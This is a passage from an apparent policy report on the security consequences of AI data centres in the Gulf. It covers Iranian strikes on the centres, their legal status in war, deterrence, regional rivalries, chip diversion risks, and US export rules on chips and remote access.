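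The delay alone would make the UAE about four months slower than the United States. Insuring a $30 billion project such as Stargate UAE would cost $150 million a year. State investors can absorb such costs, and satellite images in July suggested that work on the campus was continuing. An American cloud company that can choose between countries has less reason to accept these costs. Staff may be harder to keep than investors. Only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country, compared with more than 90 per cent of Israel's, so most have an obvious alternative abroad if missile attacks resume.

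Builders can reduce the danger by dispersing computing across several sites, as the UAE reportedly plans to do with its campus. Iran would have to hit more places, but each site would need its own power, cooling, fibre and guards. Military computing is easier to hide. The 700-chip staff system estimated earlier would draw about 2 megawatts and could fit in a bunker. A 5-gigawatt campus could not be built underground, and its cooling equipment and electrical connections would be exposed wherever the chips were placed.

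### When may a force attack a data centre?

The law of armed conflict protects civilian objects, but an object can lose that protection through its use. The usual test comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. An attacker may strike an object only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action" and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The UAE and Bahrain have joined the Protocol. The United States and Iran signed it but did not ratify it, and Israel did neither, but most states regard this test as customary law that binds everyone.

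The test depends on a building's function, so neither the company's nationality nor the label "AI" determines whether the building is a military objective. An Amazon building that processes only bank payments remains civilian even if Amazon serves the Pentagon elsewhere. It can become a military objective if it handles drone video for an air force. The law sets no minimum share of servers that must be in military use, so a few racks might be enough if the air force depended on them.

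An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The attacker must cancel a strike if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property is excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. It must also take feasible precautions, such as choosing a weapon or a time of day that would do less harm. Suppose an Emirati unit used 700 of the 35,000 chips at a site that also held hospital records. An Iranian commander would have to weigh the value of stopping that unit against staff deaths and, in the view of most lawyers now, foreseeable harm to patients when the hospital lost its systems. If the unit could move its work to another site within an hour, the military advantage of the strike would be small.

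Lawyers disagree about how to count civilian harm when a building has both military and civilian uses. Some hold that once part of a building becomes a military objective, damage to the rest no longer counts as civilian harm, though injuries to people still do. Others, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, would also count the loss of the building's civilian functions. The second view fits a data centre better, since destroying one mainly harms people elsewhere who depend on its services. American military doctrine also treats some economic assets that sustain a war effort as military objectives, a position that many other governments reject. An Iranian lawyer could use that argument to justify attacking a data-centre campus that earns money for a state at war.

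Under these rules, Iran's stated reason for attacking the Bahrain site, support for American forces, could justify the attack only if the site provided some of that support, and the attack would still have to be proportionate. The threat against Stargate UAE had a weaker basis, because Iran promised retaliation for the bombing of power plants regardless of what the campus was doing. The Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, though states dispute whether that ban binds countries that never ratified the Protocol. The July export rule does not change the status of Emirati data centres, because making the armed forces eligible to receive chips does not establish that they use them.

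As a party to the Protocol, the UAE also has a duty when defending itself to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. A separate site for military computing would meet this duty better than a locked room in a commercial data centre. It would also remove Iran's best legal argument for bombing the commercial data centre.

### Do American data centres deter attack?

When the Gulf deals were announced in 2025, some observers suspected that the buyers wanted American protection as well as chips. The reasoning is that the United States would defend a country where leading American companies had billions of dollars of equipment, and that Iran, knowing this, would hold back. Oil once gave the United States a similar reason to care about the Gulf, and AI might take over that role as oil loses importance.

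The war was evidence against the theory that American-owned AI infrastructure protects the Gulf states. Iran struck American-owned data centres on the second day, hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July and threatened the largest American-backed project in the region by name. Just Security concludes that the deals did not bind the United States to the Gulf's defence and left Abu Dhabi and Riyadh dealing with the consequences of an American war. Bahrain's case is especially discouraging because Iran fired at the country repeatedly even though it hosts the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet, a far stronger American commitment than a data centre.

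But the war was a poor test of peacetime deterrence. The United States was already bombing Iran when drones hit Amazon's data centres, so the threat of American retaliation could do little to deter the attack. Deterrence might work better against a limited attack in peacetime, when Iran would have more to lose. There is also no good way to separate the data centres' influence on Washington from that of bases, oil and shipping. In 2026 the UAE supported the United States in the war and then received easier access to chips, which suggests that security cooperation was partly a cause of AI cooperation rather than a result of it.

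Zolfaghari's video threatened Stargate UAE, an American-backed campus in Abu Dhabi, to discourage Washington from bombing power plants in Iran. It is impossible to tell whether the threat influenced Trump, who had already postponed such attacks twice before the video appeared. If it did, Stargate UAE helped deter the United States rather than Iran. Such threats become more valuable to Iran as American companies install more equipment within its range.

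If Qatar's draft leads to a settlement, Iran would have to consider whether hitting an American-run data centre was worth restarting the war. The deterrence claim would then be more plausible than it was in March, but such data centres would still offer the UAE little protection in a war that Washington began.

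## How could unequal access affect Israel and rivalries among the Gulf states?

States that are not at war with the UAE also have to assess how its data centres affect them. Since July 2026 the Emirati government and approved companies have been able to import American AI chips without a licence, while Saudi buyers still need one. Israel has long been the region's technological leader, but its neighbours now plan to build more computing capacity than it has at home. No government is publicly known to have built up its forces in response to another's AI chips. If that happens, it will probably start between Saudi Arabia and the UAE, whose quarrel over Yemen led to Saudi air strikes at the end of 2025.

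### When a data centre could start an arms race

A state that strengthens its defences can frighten a neighbour into arming too, which leaves the first state less safe than before. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Suppose neither of two states plans to attack the other, but one spends heavily on air-defence missiles because it fears an attack. Its neighbour's air force is now a much weaker deterrent, and the neighbour sees that the first state could attack with less risk of retaliation. The neighbour responds by spending heavily on missiles that can get past the defences, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

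AI infrastructure can set this off only if a rival notices a military capability. A ten-square-mile campus is easy to see, but most of its computing may serve banks and foreign companies. The 700-chip staff system estimated earlier could sit unnoticed in an ordinary building. A neighbour watching satellite images might therefore overestimate the campus's military value and miss the smaller system.

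The rival must also be unsure of the owner's intentions. Another political scientist, Robert Jervis, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Data centres are an extreme case, because a state can use the same chips to plan air defences and air strikes. But uncertainty about the chips matters little between close allies, who don't expect an attack, or between open enemies, who already expect one.

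Finally, the rival must be able to respond. A Gulf state that wants more GB300s needs American permission, so rivals would compete for chips largely by lobbying Washington and promising investment. Matching a neighbour's everyday military AI is much easier. Saudi Arabia's Humain has a licence for 50 times as many chips as the 700-chip system needs, and anyone can download an open model. A race in everyday military AI should therefore slow down early. A long race is more likely in hacking, which can use far more chips. A rival could also aim more missiles at the data centre instead of acquiring chips, as Iran threatened to do.

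The region's closest example of a security dilemma so far involves air defence. Israel sent the UAE its Iron Dome system, which can only shoot down incoming weapons. But RUSI's *Iran War Grew UAE–Israel Security Ties* (2026) argues that Tehran is unlikely to distinguish between the UAE defending itself and joining an alliance against Iran. The example is imperfect because Iran was already firing at the UAE when the system arrived.

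### Israel's qualitative military edge

American law commits the United States to preserving Israel's "qualitative military edge". The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse § 2776* defines this as the ability to "counter and defeat any credible conventional military threat" from a state, a coalition or a non-state group, "while sustaining minimal damages and casualties", through superior weapons and superior systems for command, communication, intelligence and surveillance. AI can improve all of those systems, so the definition is broad enough to cover the military capabilities that a data centre provides.

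Before a large arms sale, the president sends Congress a formal certification. If the buyer is any Middle Eastern country other than Israel, the certification must include a determination that the sale will not harm Israel's edge over military threats to it. For major equipment such as fighter aircraft, the president must also explain how the sale would change the regional balance, how Israel could respond, what new equipment or training Israel might need, and what assurances it has asked for or received. Congress normally has 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution, which the president can veto.

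U.S. law requires the president to assess Israel's military edge continuously and to use the results when reviewing arms sales to the region. American officials also consult Israel before significant sales and send Congress classified reports, according to The Jerusalem Post.

None of these steps appears to apply to AI chips. The certification covers "defense articles or defense services" under the arms-export law. BIS, the Commerce Department's licensing agency, controls GB300s under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a separate set of rules for dual-use goods. On that wording, the F-35 fighters that President Trump promised Saudi Arabia in November 2025 would need a determination about Israel, but 35,000 GB300s would not. The EAR also cover less sensitive military equipment, which Emirati forces can now receive without a licence and which doesn't seem to need a determination either.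 Israel may have more reason to worry about that equipment than about the chips.

The EAR treat AI chips as a matter of regional security and set out the licence requirement in eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* (2026). For other goods controlled on the same grounds, such as parts for night-vision equipment, Commerce has considered whether an export would upset a region's military balance against American interests. But officials make that judgement when someone applies for a licence, and an approved Emirati buyer no longer has to apply. The explanation of the UAE rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) cites cooperation against Iran, Hamas and Hezbollah, all enemies of Israel, but does not mention Israel's military edge.

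Israel's access to the chips is probably no worse than the UAE's. BIS does not currently enforce the licence requirement for most buyers in its country group A:6, which has long included Israel. If Israel is still in that group, its companies can generally buy the chips without a licence. Morningstar reported that Israel and Qatar would together get up to 500,000 American chips. Qatar's agreement covers 300,000, which leaves up to 200,000 for Israel, nearly six times the number in G42's licence of November 2025.

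The UAE's advantage over Israel is in other goods. In July it gained the widest form of Strategic Trade Authorization, an exemption that lets buyers receive many sensitive items without individual licences. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* limits the exemption to approved Emirati bodies, which include the armed forces. A note in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse § 8604* records that Congress told the president in 2014 to take steps so that Israel could have the same form, but the UAE appears to have received it before Israel.

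### Israel and the UAE

After the Biden administration put Israel in the restricted second tier of its chip-export rule in January 2025, a committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, held an emergency meeting, according to Ynetnews' *Left out of the future*. Israeli officials are not publicly known to have made a similar protest over the UAE's new status. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* quotes critics of the July rule, but they were Americans, worried about the security of the data centres and about financial ties between Trump and Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42.

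Israeli analysts were worried well before the rule. In *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*, published in January 2026, Ilan Zalayat of Tel Aviv University's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) expected Gulf money and computing to draw experts and investment away from Israel. Gulf states could then develop military and intelligence capabilities that only Israel had possessed in the region. Washington would also need Israel's intelligence and cyber skills less, and so have less reason to side with it in a dispute with a Gulf state.

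The military part of this argument depends more on people than on chips. Israel's Unit 8200 already had a large trained staff when it began using Microsoft's cloud. The UAE can buy cloud services much faster than it can train a similar staff, especially because most of its AI specialists come from abroad. Israel's government also seems to think that computing power alone is not enough. The Israel Innovation Authority's *AI Strategy 2026* (2026) forecasts that economic value will move from training models to building applications, which it describes as an area of Israeli strength.

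Zalayat's prediction about influence in Washington has more support. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to The Jerusalem Post, that Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years and went directly to the White House after the war with Iran began. They received a status that Congress had sought for Israel 12 years earlier. The UAE did not need Israel's help to get it, though that does not show that Israel lost anything.

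Military cooperation between Israel and the UAE is closer than ever. The two countries established diplomatic relations in 2020 under the Abraham Accords, American-brokered agreements between Israel and Arab states. After the Houthis attacked the UAE from Yemen in 2022, Israel reportedly supplied it with SPYDER and Barak air-defence systems. Early in the 2026 war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu spoke to the Emirati president and then ordered the Israeli army to send an Iron Dome battery, interceptors and several dozen operators. Axios' *Israel sent "Iron Dome" system and troops to UAE during Iran war* attributes this account to Israeli and American officials. Israel had never before sent an Iron Dome battery to another country, and it was under heavy attack itself at the time.

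Binnie reported that on 12 May the American ambassador to Israel, Mike Huckabee, confirmed the deployment, although Huckabee spoke of "batteries" in the plural. Reports differ on how much the system achieved. An Israeli official told Axios in April that it had intercepted dozens of Iranian missiles, but RUSI describes an interception on 4 May as reportedly its first operational use in the UAE. Israeli aircraft also bombed short-range missiles in southern Iran before crews could fire them at the Gulf states.

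Israel put its own soldiers and a prized weapon in the UAE, where the hosts could learn how both worked. Neither government would have agreed to this if it regarded the other as a likely enemy. Their cooperation has also continued since the heaviest fighting. Zalayat had predicted that Gulf states would want stronger air defences for their data centres and that Israel could supply them. In September, Globes' *Israel in talks to sell air defense system to UAE* (2026) relayed a report that the two countries were negotiating a sale, with American involvement, to fill a gap in Emirati defences. The report did not link the sale to data centres.

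The evidence shows Israel and the UAE working as partners, while the loss of Israel's edge to Emirati AI is a forecast. Another INSS analysis, *The UAE’s AI Diplomacy*, welcomes American technology ties with the UAE as support for the Abraham Accords, but calls for oversight to keep sensitive technology from China and Iran. Still, an Emirati data centre will outlast the leaders who trust each other today, and a future government in Abu Dhabi could have the same chips and better-trained staff but be less friendly to Israel. RUSI also notes that open cooperation with Israel already damages the UAE's reputation among Arabs and gives Iran another reason to attack it.

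### Saudi Arabia and the UAE

Saudi Arabia and the UAE intervened in Yemen together in 2015 but later backed rival local forces. In early December 2025, the Southern Transitional Council, a separatist group backed by the UAE, seized much of Hadramawt, a province on the Saudi border. On 30 December the Saudi-led coalition bombed the port of Mukalla, saying it had hit weapons and vehicles shipped to the separatists from the Emirati port of Fujairah. The UAE denied that the cargo included weapons and announced the same day that it would withdraw its remaining troops from Yemen. The two governments also compete for influence in Sudan. By May 2026 the UAE had left OPEC, the oil producers' group in which Saudi Arabia is the dominant member.

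AI had no visible part in the fighting over Hadramawt, but the fighting gives Saudi planners a practical reason to think about Emirati computing. In another dispute over Yemen, the UAE could use the radar satellites of G42's Space42 to track Saudi-backed convoys and pass their positions to local partners. This is an inference from what the satellites can do, but the possibility could be enough to make a Saudi commander want similar satellites or a way to hide the convoys.

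The two countries also have competing AI programmes. The table combines INSS's January 2026 figures for data centres and planned capacity with the terms of chip access in December.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in January 2026 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| Planned capacity | 5 GW at the Abu Dhabi campus | More than 6 GW within a decade | At most about 0.5 GW by 2030 |
| Access to American AI chips | No licence for the government and approved companies | Licence needed | Licences promised through 2028 |

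The UAE started earlier and created an AI ministry in 2017. Saudi Arabia is spending more, wants to rank third in the world behind the United States and China, and intends to train 100,000 specialists by 2030. Zalayat thought Saudi Arabia might overtake the UAE within a few years. He also described the two countries' programmes as a new part of an old rivalry, with competition mainly over investors, companies and skilled workers. Such competition can be fierce without being military, since losing a cloud company to Riyadh would cost the UAE money but would not weaken its air defences.

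In November 2025, Washington approved the same number of chips for the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, but the July rule ended this equal treatment. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) notes that the UAE was the first Arab country to enter Group A:5, the export category that includes America's closest allies.

Just Security predicted in July that Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel would seek similar terms, and doubted that Washington could keep favouring the UAE. In their own campaign, Emirati officials cited India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major American defence partner. Riyadh could cite the UAE in the same way, especially since Trump named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally in November 2025. If Washington agreed, access would become more equal because more chips would be exempt from licence review.

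Saudi Arabia could also buy Chinese technology. By Zalayat's account, it costs the Gulf states tens of per cent less than the American equivalent and usually comes without conditions on human rights or military use. However, Saudi Arabia had to keep its Blackwell chips physically separate from any Huawei systems to win American approval, so a large Chinese purchase could put its supply of better chips at risk.

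Of the pairs considered here, this one comes closest to meeting the conditions for a security dilemma over AI. Each state can see the other's building programme, the strikes in Yemen damaged trust, and both have the money to respond. So far, their dispute over Yemen has turned violent, but their race in AI has been commercial. A military race in AI remains a prediction, and the war with Iran makes one less likely, since Iran attacked both countries and both struck back. If Qatar's draft settlement succeeds, that shared danger could fade, and the two might worry more about each other.

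### Qatar and its rivals

Zalayat judged Qatar to be the most immediate security threat to Israel among the Gulf AI powers, although its AI programme was the smallest. He cited Qatar's support for Hamas and its ownership of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, which he accused of hostile propaganda. He expected Qatar to use its own AI for much more sophisticated influence campaigns and urged Israel to block transfers of critical technology to Qatar.

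The November chip agreement makes Qatar's programme look bigger than it did in January. At 2 to 3 kilowatts each, 300,000 chips would need 600 to 900 megawatts, more than the half a gigawatt that Zalayat expected by 2030. But an influence campaign would need very few of them. At the cautious rate of 6,000 tokens a second assumed earlier for a chip running an open language model, one chip could generate 100 posts of 60 tokens every second, or about 8.6 million a day. Qatar could have done that years ago with a handful of rented processors. More chips don't solve the hard parts, which are running believable accounts and finding readers.

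Qatar has reasons to fear Israel that are unrelated to AI. In September 2025 Israeli aircraft bombed a building in Doha to kill Hamas leaders who were there for ceasefire talks. That attack alone would justify Qatari spending on radar and air defence. The hostility between the two countries is well documented, but an AI-driven influence campaign is only a prediction, and chips are at most a minor part of the problem.

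Qatar's relations with its Gulf neighbours are calmer. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain cut off trade and travel with Qatar from 2017 to 2021, and Turkey sent troops to support it. After that experience, Qatar might well want computing that its neighbours can't interrupt. But there is no sign that any of the three has treated Qatar's chip agreement as a military threat. Turkey is a rival of Israel and a major drone maker, but there is too little evidence to judge whether Gulf chips affect its military planning.

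### Pax Silica

Israel, the UAE and Qatar now all belong to Pax Silica, a technology group that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, critical minerals and energy and to reduce dependence on China. Israel was a founding member, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026), and Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026.

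On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. They agreed on a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure need protection. The declaration also proposes five working groups, on policy, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience (Al-Monitor, *Middle East allies sign US AI pact*, 2026).

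Pax Silica could ease tension between Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations but would now send officials to the same meetings. Zalayat suggested in January that it could become a basis for regional regulation of AI. To reduce a security dilemma, members would have to share some information about military use, such as which data centres serve their armed forces. The reported topics concern supply chains and the theft or misuse of technology by outsiders, so the declaration does little yet to address members' fears about one another.

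Saudi Arabia did not sign the declaration. This matters little militarily, because signing does not in itself bring any chips, but it adds to a pattern in which the UAE receives signs of American trust that its larger neighbour has not. If Saudi Arabia signs later, the pattern will be less obvious, but the licence rules will remain unequal unless BIS changes them.

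## Could the chips or what they produce reach other armies and other wars?

A Gulf government could give a foreign army access to its chips or what they produce, and a company or smuggler could do so without the government's consent. No publicly known case involves the chips that Washington has licensed since 2025. But G42 has a disputed history with China, United Nations experts and human rights groups have linked Emirati arms to several wars, and EDGE sells most of its weapons abroad. New American rules restrict large-scale Chinese use of Gulf data centres but do much less to control finished models and data, which are easy to copy and leave no physical trace.

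### Four kinds of onward transfer

Onward transfer means giving a third party an item, the use of it, or something produced with it. Someone in the Gulf could ship the chips abroad, rent them to a foreign customer over the internet, send out a model or data made with them, or export weapons improved using them.

| Transfer | Physical trace | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the chips | Yes: missing hardware, serial numbers | Shipping and customs papers |
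| Renting them remotely | None | Customer accounts, payments, network logs |
| Passing on a trained model or data | None, unless it travels on a drive | Logs of the copying, if the operator kept any |
| Exporting weapons improved with them | Yes: the weapon or its wreckage | Contracts and export permits |

Moving the chips would help a Chinese AI company more than a militia. At the power ratio given earlier, a rack of 72 GB300s needs about 200 kilowatts, and an armed group in the desert would struggle to supply that much power and cool the rack. A militia would gain more from what the chips produce. For example, an analyst in Abu Dhabi could use AI to find 100 vehicles in satellite images and send their positions to a commander in another country without moving any chips. The list would take up about 5 kilobytes, far less than a photograph.

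Weapons are easier to trace. An investigator can read the serial numbers on a crashed drone and identify its processor, but cannot tell from the wreck whether the maker trained the software on a GB300 in Abu Dhabi or on a rented chip in Virginia.

The UAE is also a trading hub, so sensitive goods can pass through it without the state's approval. According to a Financial Times investigation based on leaked commercial and shipping records, Iran's Revolutionary Guards used a network based in the UAE to buy Chinese satellite communications equipment linked to their drone and missile programme (News Times, *Iran secretly bought Chinese satellite tech via UAE*, 2026). The Guards later fired on the UAE, so the Emirati government probably did not want them to have the equipment. AI chips are small and valuable, which makes them attractive to the same kind of smuggler.

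### G42 and Huawei

G42 depended on Chinese technology before it turned to American suppliers. Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company under US sanctions, provided its technology infrastructure, according to American officials cited by the New York Times (Fortune, 2023). In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would switch to American hardware, telling the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2023).

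In early 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, told the Commerce Department that G42 still had "active relationships with blacklisted entities", including Huawei. G42 replied that such partnerships were standard practice among global technology firms, Space War reported.

In 2023 the CIA sent an officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to find out whether G42 could be trusted. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that Emirati officials also learned through Gannon what changes Washington wanted. G42 then replaced Chinese technology, reduced its business with China and accepted security conditions. Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024 under a binding security agreement, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Two months later a White House adviser,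 Tarun Chhabra, called the investment a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024).

G42 moved its China fund to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, which took the holdings off G42's books but kept them in the emirate. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats on the Trump family's business with the UAE, cites reporting that G42 did this to obscure its ties to Beijing. But owning shares in a Chinese company doesn't give that company access to G42's servers. Huawei equipment inside G42's network was the more direct danger, and the available accounts agree that G42 promised to remove it.

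### The missile allegation

The most serious allegation against G42 concerns Chinese air-to-air missiles. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American spy agencies had obtained intelligence in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei, and that China's military used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 missiles. Two of the newspaper's sources said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025) reported that G42 rejected the claims as "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent".

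Even the American officials who believed the intelligence disagreed about whether G42 knew that the technology would reach the Chinese military, and the UAE may not have broken any law. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank that wanted the US government to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE, called the report unconfirmed in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025).

Later accounts have made the allegation sound worse. The Senate Democrats' report says G42 provided *American* technology, and American Security Project's *The United States' Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* refers to American semiconductors allegedly used to enhance the missiles. The sources quoted in 2025 described software and did not mention chips. That matters because a limit on chip numbers would not stop a company from sending software to China. If the allegation is true, this is the closest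 known precedent for onward transfer by a Gulf AI company, though it happened before G42's promises to Washington and the chip deals.

American suspicion of the UAE went beyond G42. In 2021 the Biden administration pressed it to stop work on a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi that might have had a military purpose, and intelligence leaked in 2023 suggested that the work was continuing. Saudi Arabia faces similar doubts. Humain has pledged to divest from China, but its pledge would not cover the Saudi armed forces' own networks. Ynetnews' *US intelligence fears China could access F-35 technology in $24B Saudi deal* (September 2026) reported that Pentagon assessments warned about Riyadh's military ties with Beijing and its use of Chinese telecommunications equipment.

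### The 2026 rules on Chinese access

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad as well as shipments to China. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May 2026 because exporters had asked whether a rule from November 2023 was still in force, confirmed that it was. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. The buyer's own location makes no difference, so a seller needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai, but not to supply approved Emirati companies. The guidance let legitimate data centres keep using chips they already had.

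A Chinese company could still rent the chips. BIS decided in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley. Individual licences could forbid such rentals, but there was no general ban.

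A scandal in November 2026 exposed the weakness of relying on a buyer's address. Arab News' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026) reported that Washington was preparing to blacklist Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore whose controlling shareholder is alleged to be a spy for Beijing. Arab News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, had resigned amid scrutiny of ties to a Chinese executive involved in diverting chips. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* put the Nvidia sales to China at more than $7 billion. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, that would be about 175,000 chips, five times the number in G42's licence of November 2025. No Gulf company is publicly known to have done anything comparable, but the affair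 shows how many chips can be diverted through a friendly country with a good reputation.

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security released new rules on renting out access to advanced chips, which took effect three days later. The rules, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), apply to data centres "wherever located", so they cover the Gulf without naming any Gulf state. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China or another D:5 country. The data centre itself needs a licence if it takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking about its customers. It must look into their direct and indirect owners.

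A Gulf data centre that already had large Chinese customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future exports. Software that recommends products in online shops or posts on social media is exempt. BIS will judge applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, gives the threshold for a "significant volume" as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second by Nvidia's specifications, so its TPP is about 60,000. The threshold is therefore about 200 GB300s, or fewer than three racks.

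Training the frontier model in the earlier estimate would take about 79 years on 200 chips, so the rule should stop a Chinese company from training one in a single Gulf data centre without a licence. The rule limits inference much less, since the same 200 chips could run the smaller military staff system described earlier. BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres that share work, but a determined customer could perhaps get around this by renting a few racks from each of several unrelated operators.

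The Emirati government has a strong reason to enforce the rule. BIS warned that it might impose new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade their export status, so the UAE could lose the licence-free access it gained in July. It is less clear whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule itself. Checking where chips are and who uses them takes staff, and BIS had layoffs in 2025 and lost $20 million from its budget, according to the American Security Project.

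The November rules also loosened one control by removing the export category for AI model weights, a remnant of the Biden administration's diffusion rule. The rental rule covers access to computing, so it wouldn't obviously stop an Emirati laboratory from training a model for its own use and later giving a Chinese partner a copy. Emirati laboratories already publish the weights of models such as Falcon, and a better model would be just as easy to pass on.

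### Sudan, Libya and Yemen

The best-documented allegations about Emirati arms in other countries' wars concern ordinary weapons. Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In early 2024, a United Nations panel of experts reported credible evidence that Emirati weapons were reaching the RSF through eastern Chad. In May 2025, Amnesty International identified Chinese AH-4 howitzers in Sudan and noted that the UAE was the only known importer of that model.

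The UAE denies all of this. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the UAE Assistant Minister for Security and Military Affairs* (2025) called the howitzer claims "baseless", said the UAE was not arming any side, and argued that the UN panel's latest report reflected its position. Amnesty has also reported that the RSF used EDGE armoured vehicles fitted with French equipment. Iskandarani reported that EDGE denies selling weapons used in Sudan. Senior members of Congress cited the evidence on the RSF when they opposed a $1.4 billion American arms sale to the UAE in May 2025, but the State Department approved the sale.

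UN experts concluded in 2019 that the UAE had broken the arms embargo on Libya by supplying the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander in the east, and that Turkey had broken it by supplying the other side. The UAE denied breaking the embargo. CNN and Amnesty reported the same year that militias backed by the UAE were using American-made armoured vehicles in Yemen, where the UAE fought openly as part of the Saudi-led coalition. Emirati officials denied violating the terms of sale, saying the militias were under coalition supervision. The quarrel between Saudi Arabia and the UAE at the end of 2025 included a similar dispute over a shipment to Mukalla.

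There is no public evidence that the UAE has transferred AI capabilities to a force in any of these wars, including licensed chips, models trained on them or targets found with them. The nearest regional example is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone used against Haftar's forces. UN experts reported in 2021 that it had been programmed to strike without a link to its operator, but they did not establish that one had chosen and hit a person by itself. The drone carried its computer on board and needed no Gulf data centre.

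The record is still relevant to AI. If the findings on Sudan are right, a government that secretly sent howitzers would probably also be willing to send a list of coordinates, which is cheaper and easier to deny. The Yemen case suggests that a buyer can break its promise not to pass on American equipment, or at least that buyer and seller may disagree about what the promise means. Investigators have relied heavily on photographs of hardware in these cases. If an Emirati intelligence unit analysed images of Darfur for the RSF on a computer in Abu Dhabi, they would have nothing to photograph, so the lack of known cases of such help is weak evidence that none exist.

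There are also practical reasons for doubt. A militia can use fast targeting only if it has reliable communications and enough precise weapons, and it might gain more from a few extra drones than from a better map. Sharing AI-produced intelligence may also show an ally how good the sender's satellites are. And the UAE could share useful intelligence without AI, since a human analyst can find a column of trucks in a satellite picture.

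### EDGE's exports

Open arms sales are the most ordinary way for improved Emirati capabilities to spread. EDGE exported about $3.5 billion in 2025, and its salespeople can now cite the war with Iran. EDGE's Khaled Al Zaabi told Iskandarani that only a handful of the group's products were "battle proven" before the war and that many are now. He described demand as "magnitudes" higher but gave no figures.

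Foreign buyers of EDGE's air-defence equipment might also receive the AI models that EDGE's engineers retrained during the Iranian attacks. EDGE could later send those buyers improved versions as files. Customs officers would have a record of the equipment but probably not of the updates. This is an inference, because EDGE has not said which of its wartime models it puts into export products.

Other exports depend little on AI. EDGE is building a 5,600-square-metre plant in Abu Dhabi to make small jet engines for unmanned craft, and its SkyKnight air-defence missile system is due in 2028. Faster chips might shorten the design work on both, but factories, test ranges and orders will determine how many of each reach customers.

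EDGE first concentrated on customers outside the West and invested half a billion dollars in Brazil, but it is now expanding in Europe. It opened a European headquarters in Paris in June 2026 and plans a drone factory and an engine company in France. Albert Vidal, a defence researcher at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, expects it to sell weapons made in Europe as local products. An EDGE drone built in France would need a French export licence to go to another country. The French equipment on the armoured vehicles that Amnesty reported in Sudan would have needed one too.

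## What does US law let Gulf armed forces do with the chips?

US export law lets the Emirati armed forces buy GB300s without a licence and use them for almost any military purpose except weapons of mass destruction. The state arms group EDGE needs a licence to buy the same chips, but it can probably rent time on G42's chips without one. The Saudi and Qatari armed forces still need a licence to receive chips. If a civilian company holds the chips, the conditions of its licence mainly determine what those forces may do with them.

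### How the export rules work

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Sending a chip from Abu Dhabi to Cairo is a "reexport", and a change of user or use within one country is an "in-country transfer". Either can require a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The State Department regulates fighter aircraft, missiles and most other weapons separately, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

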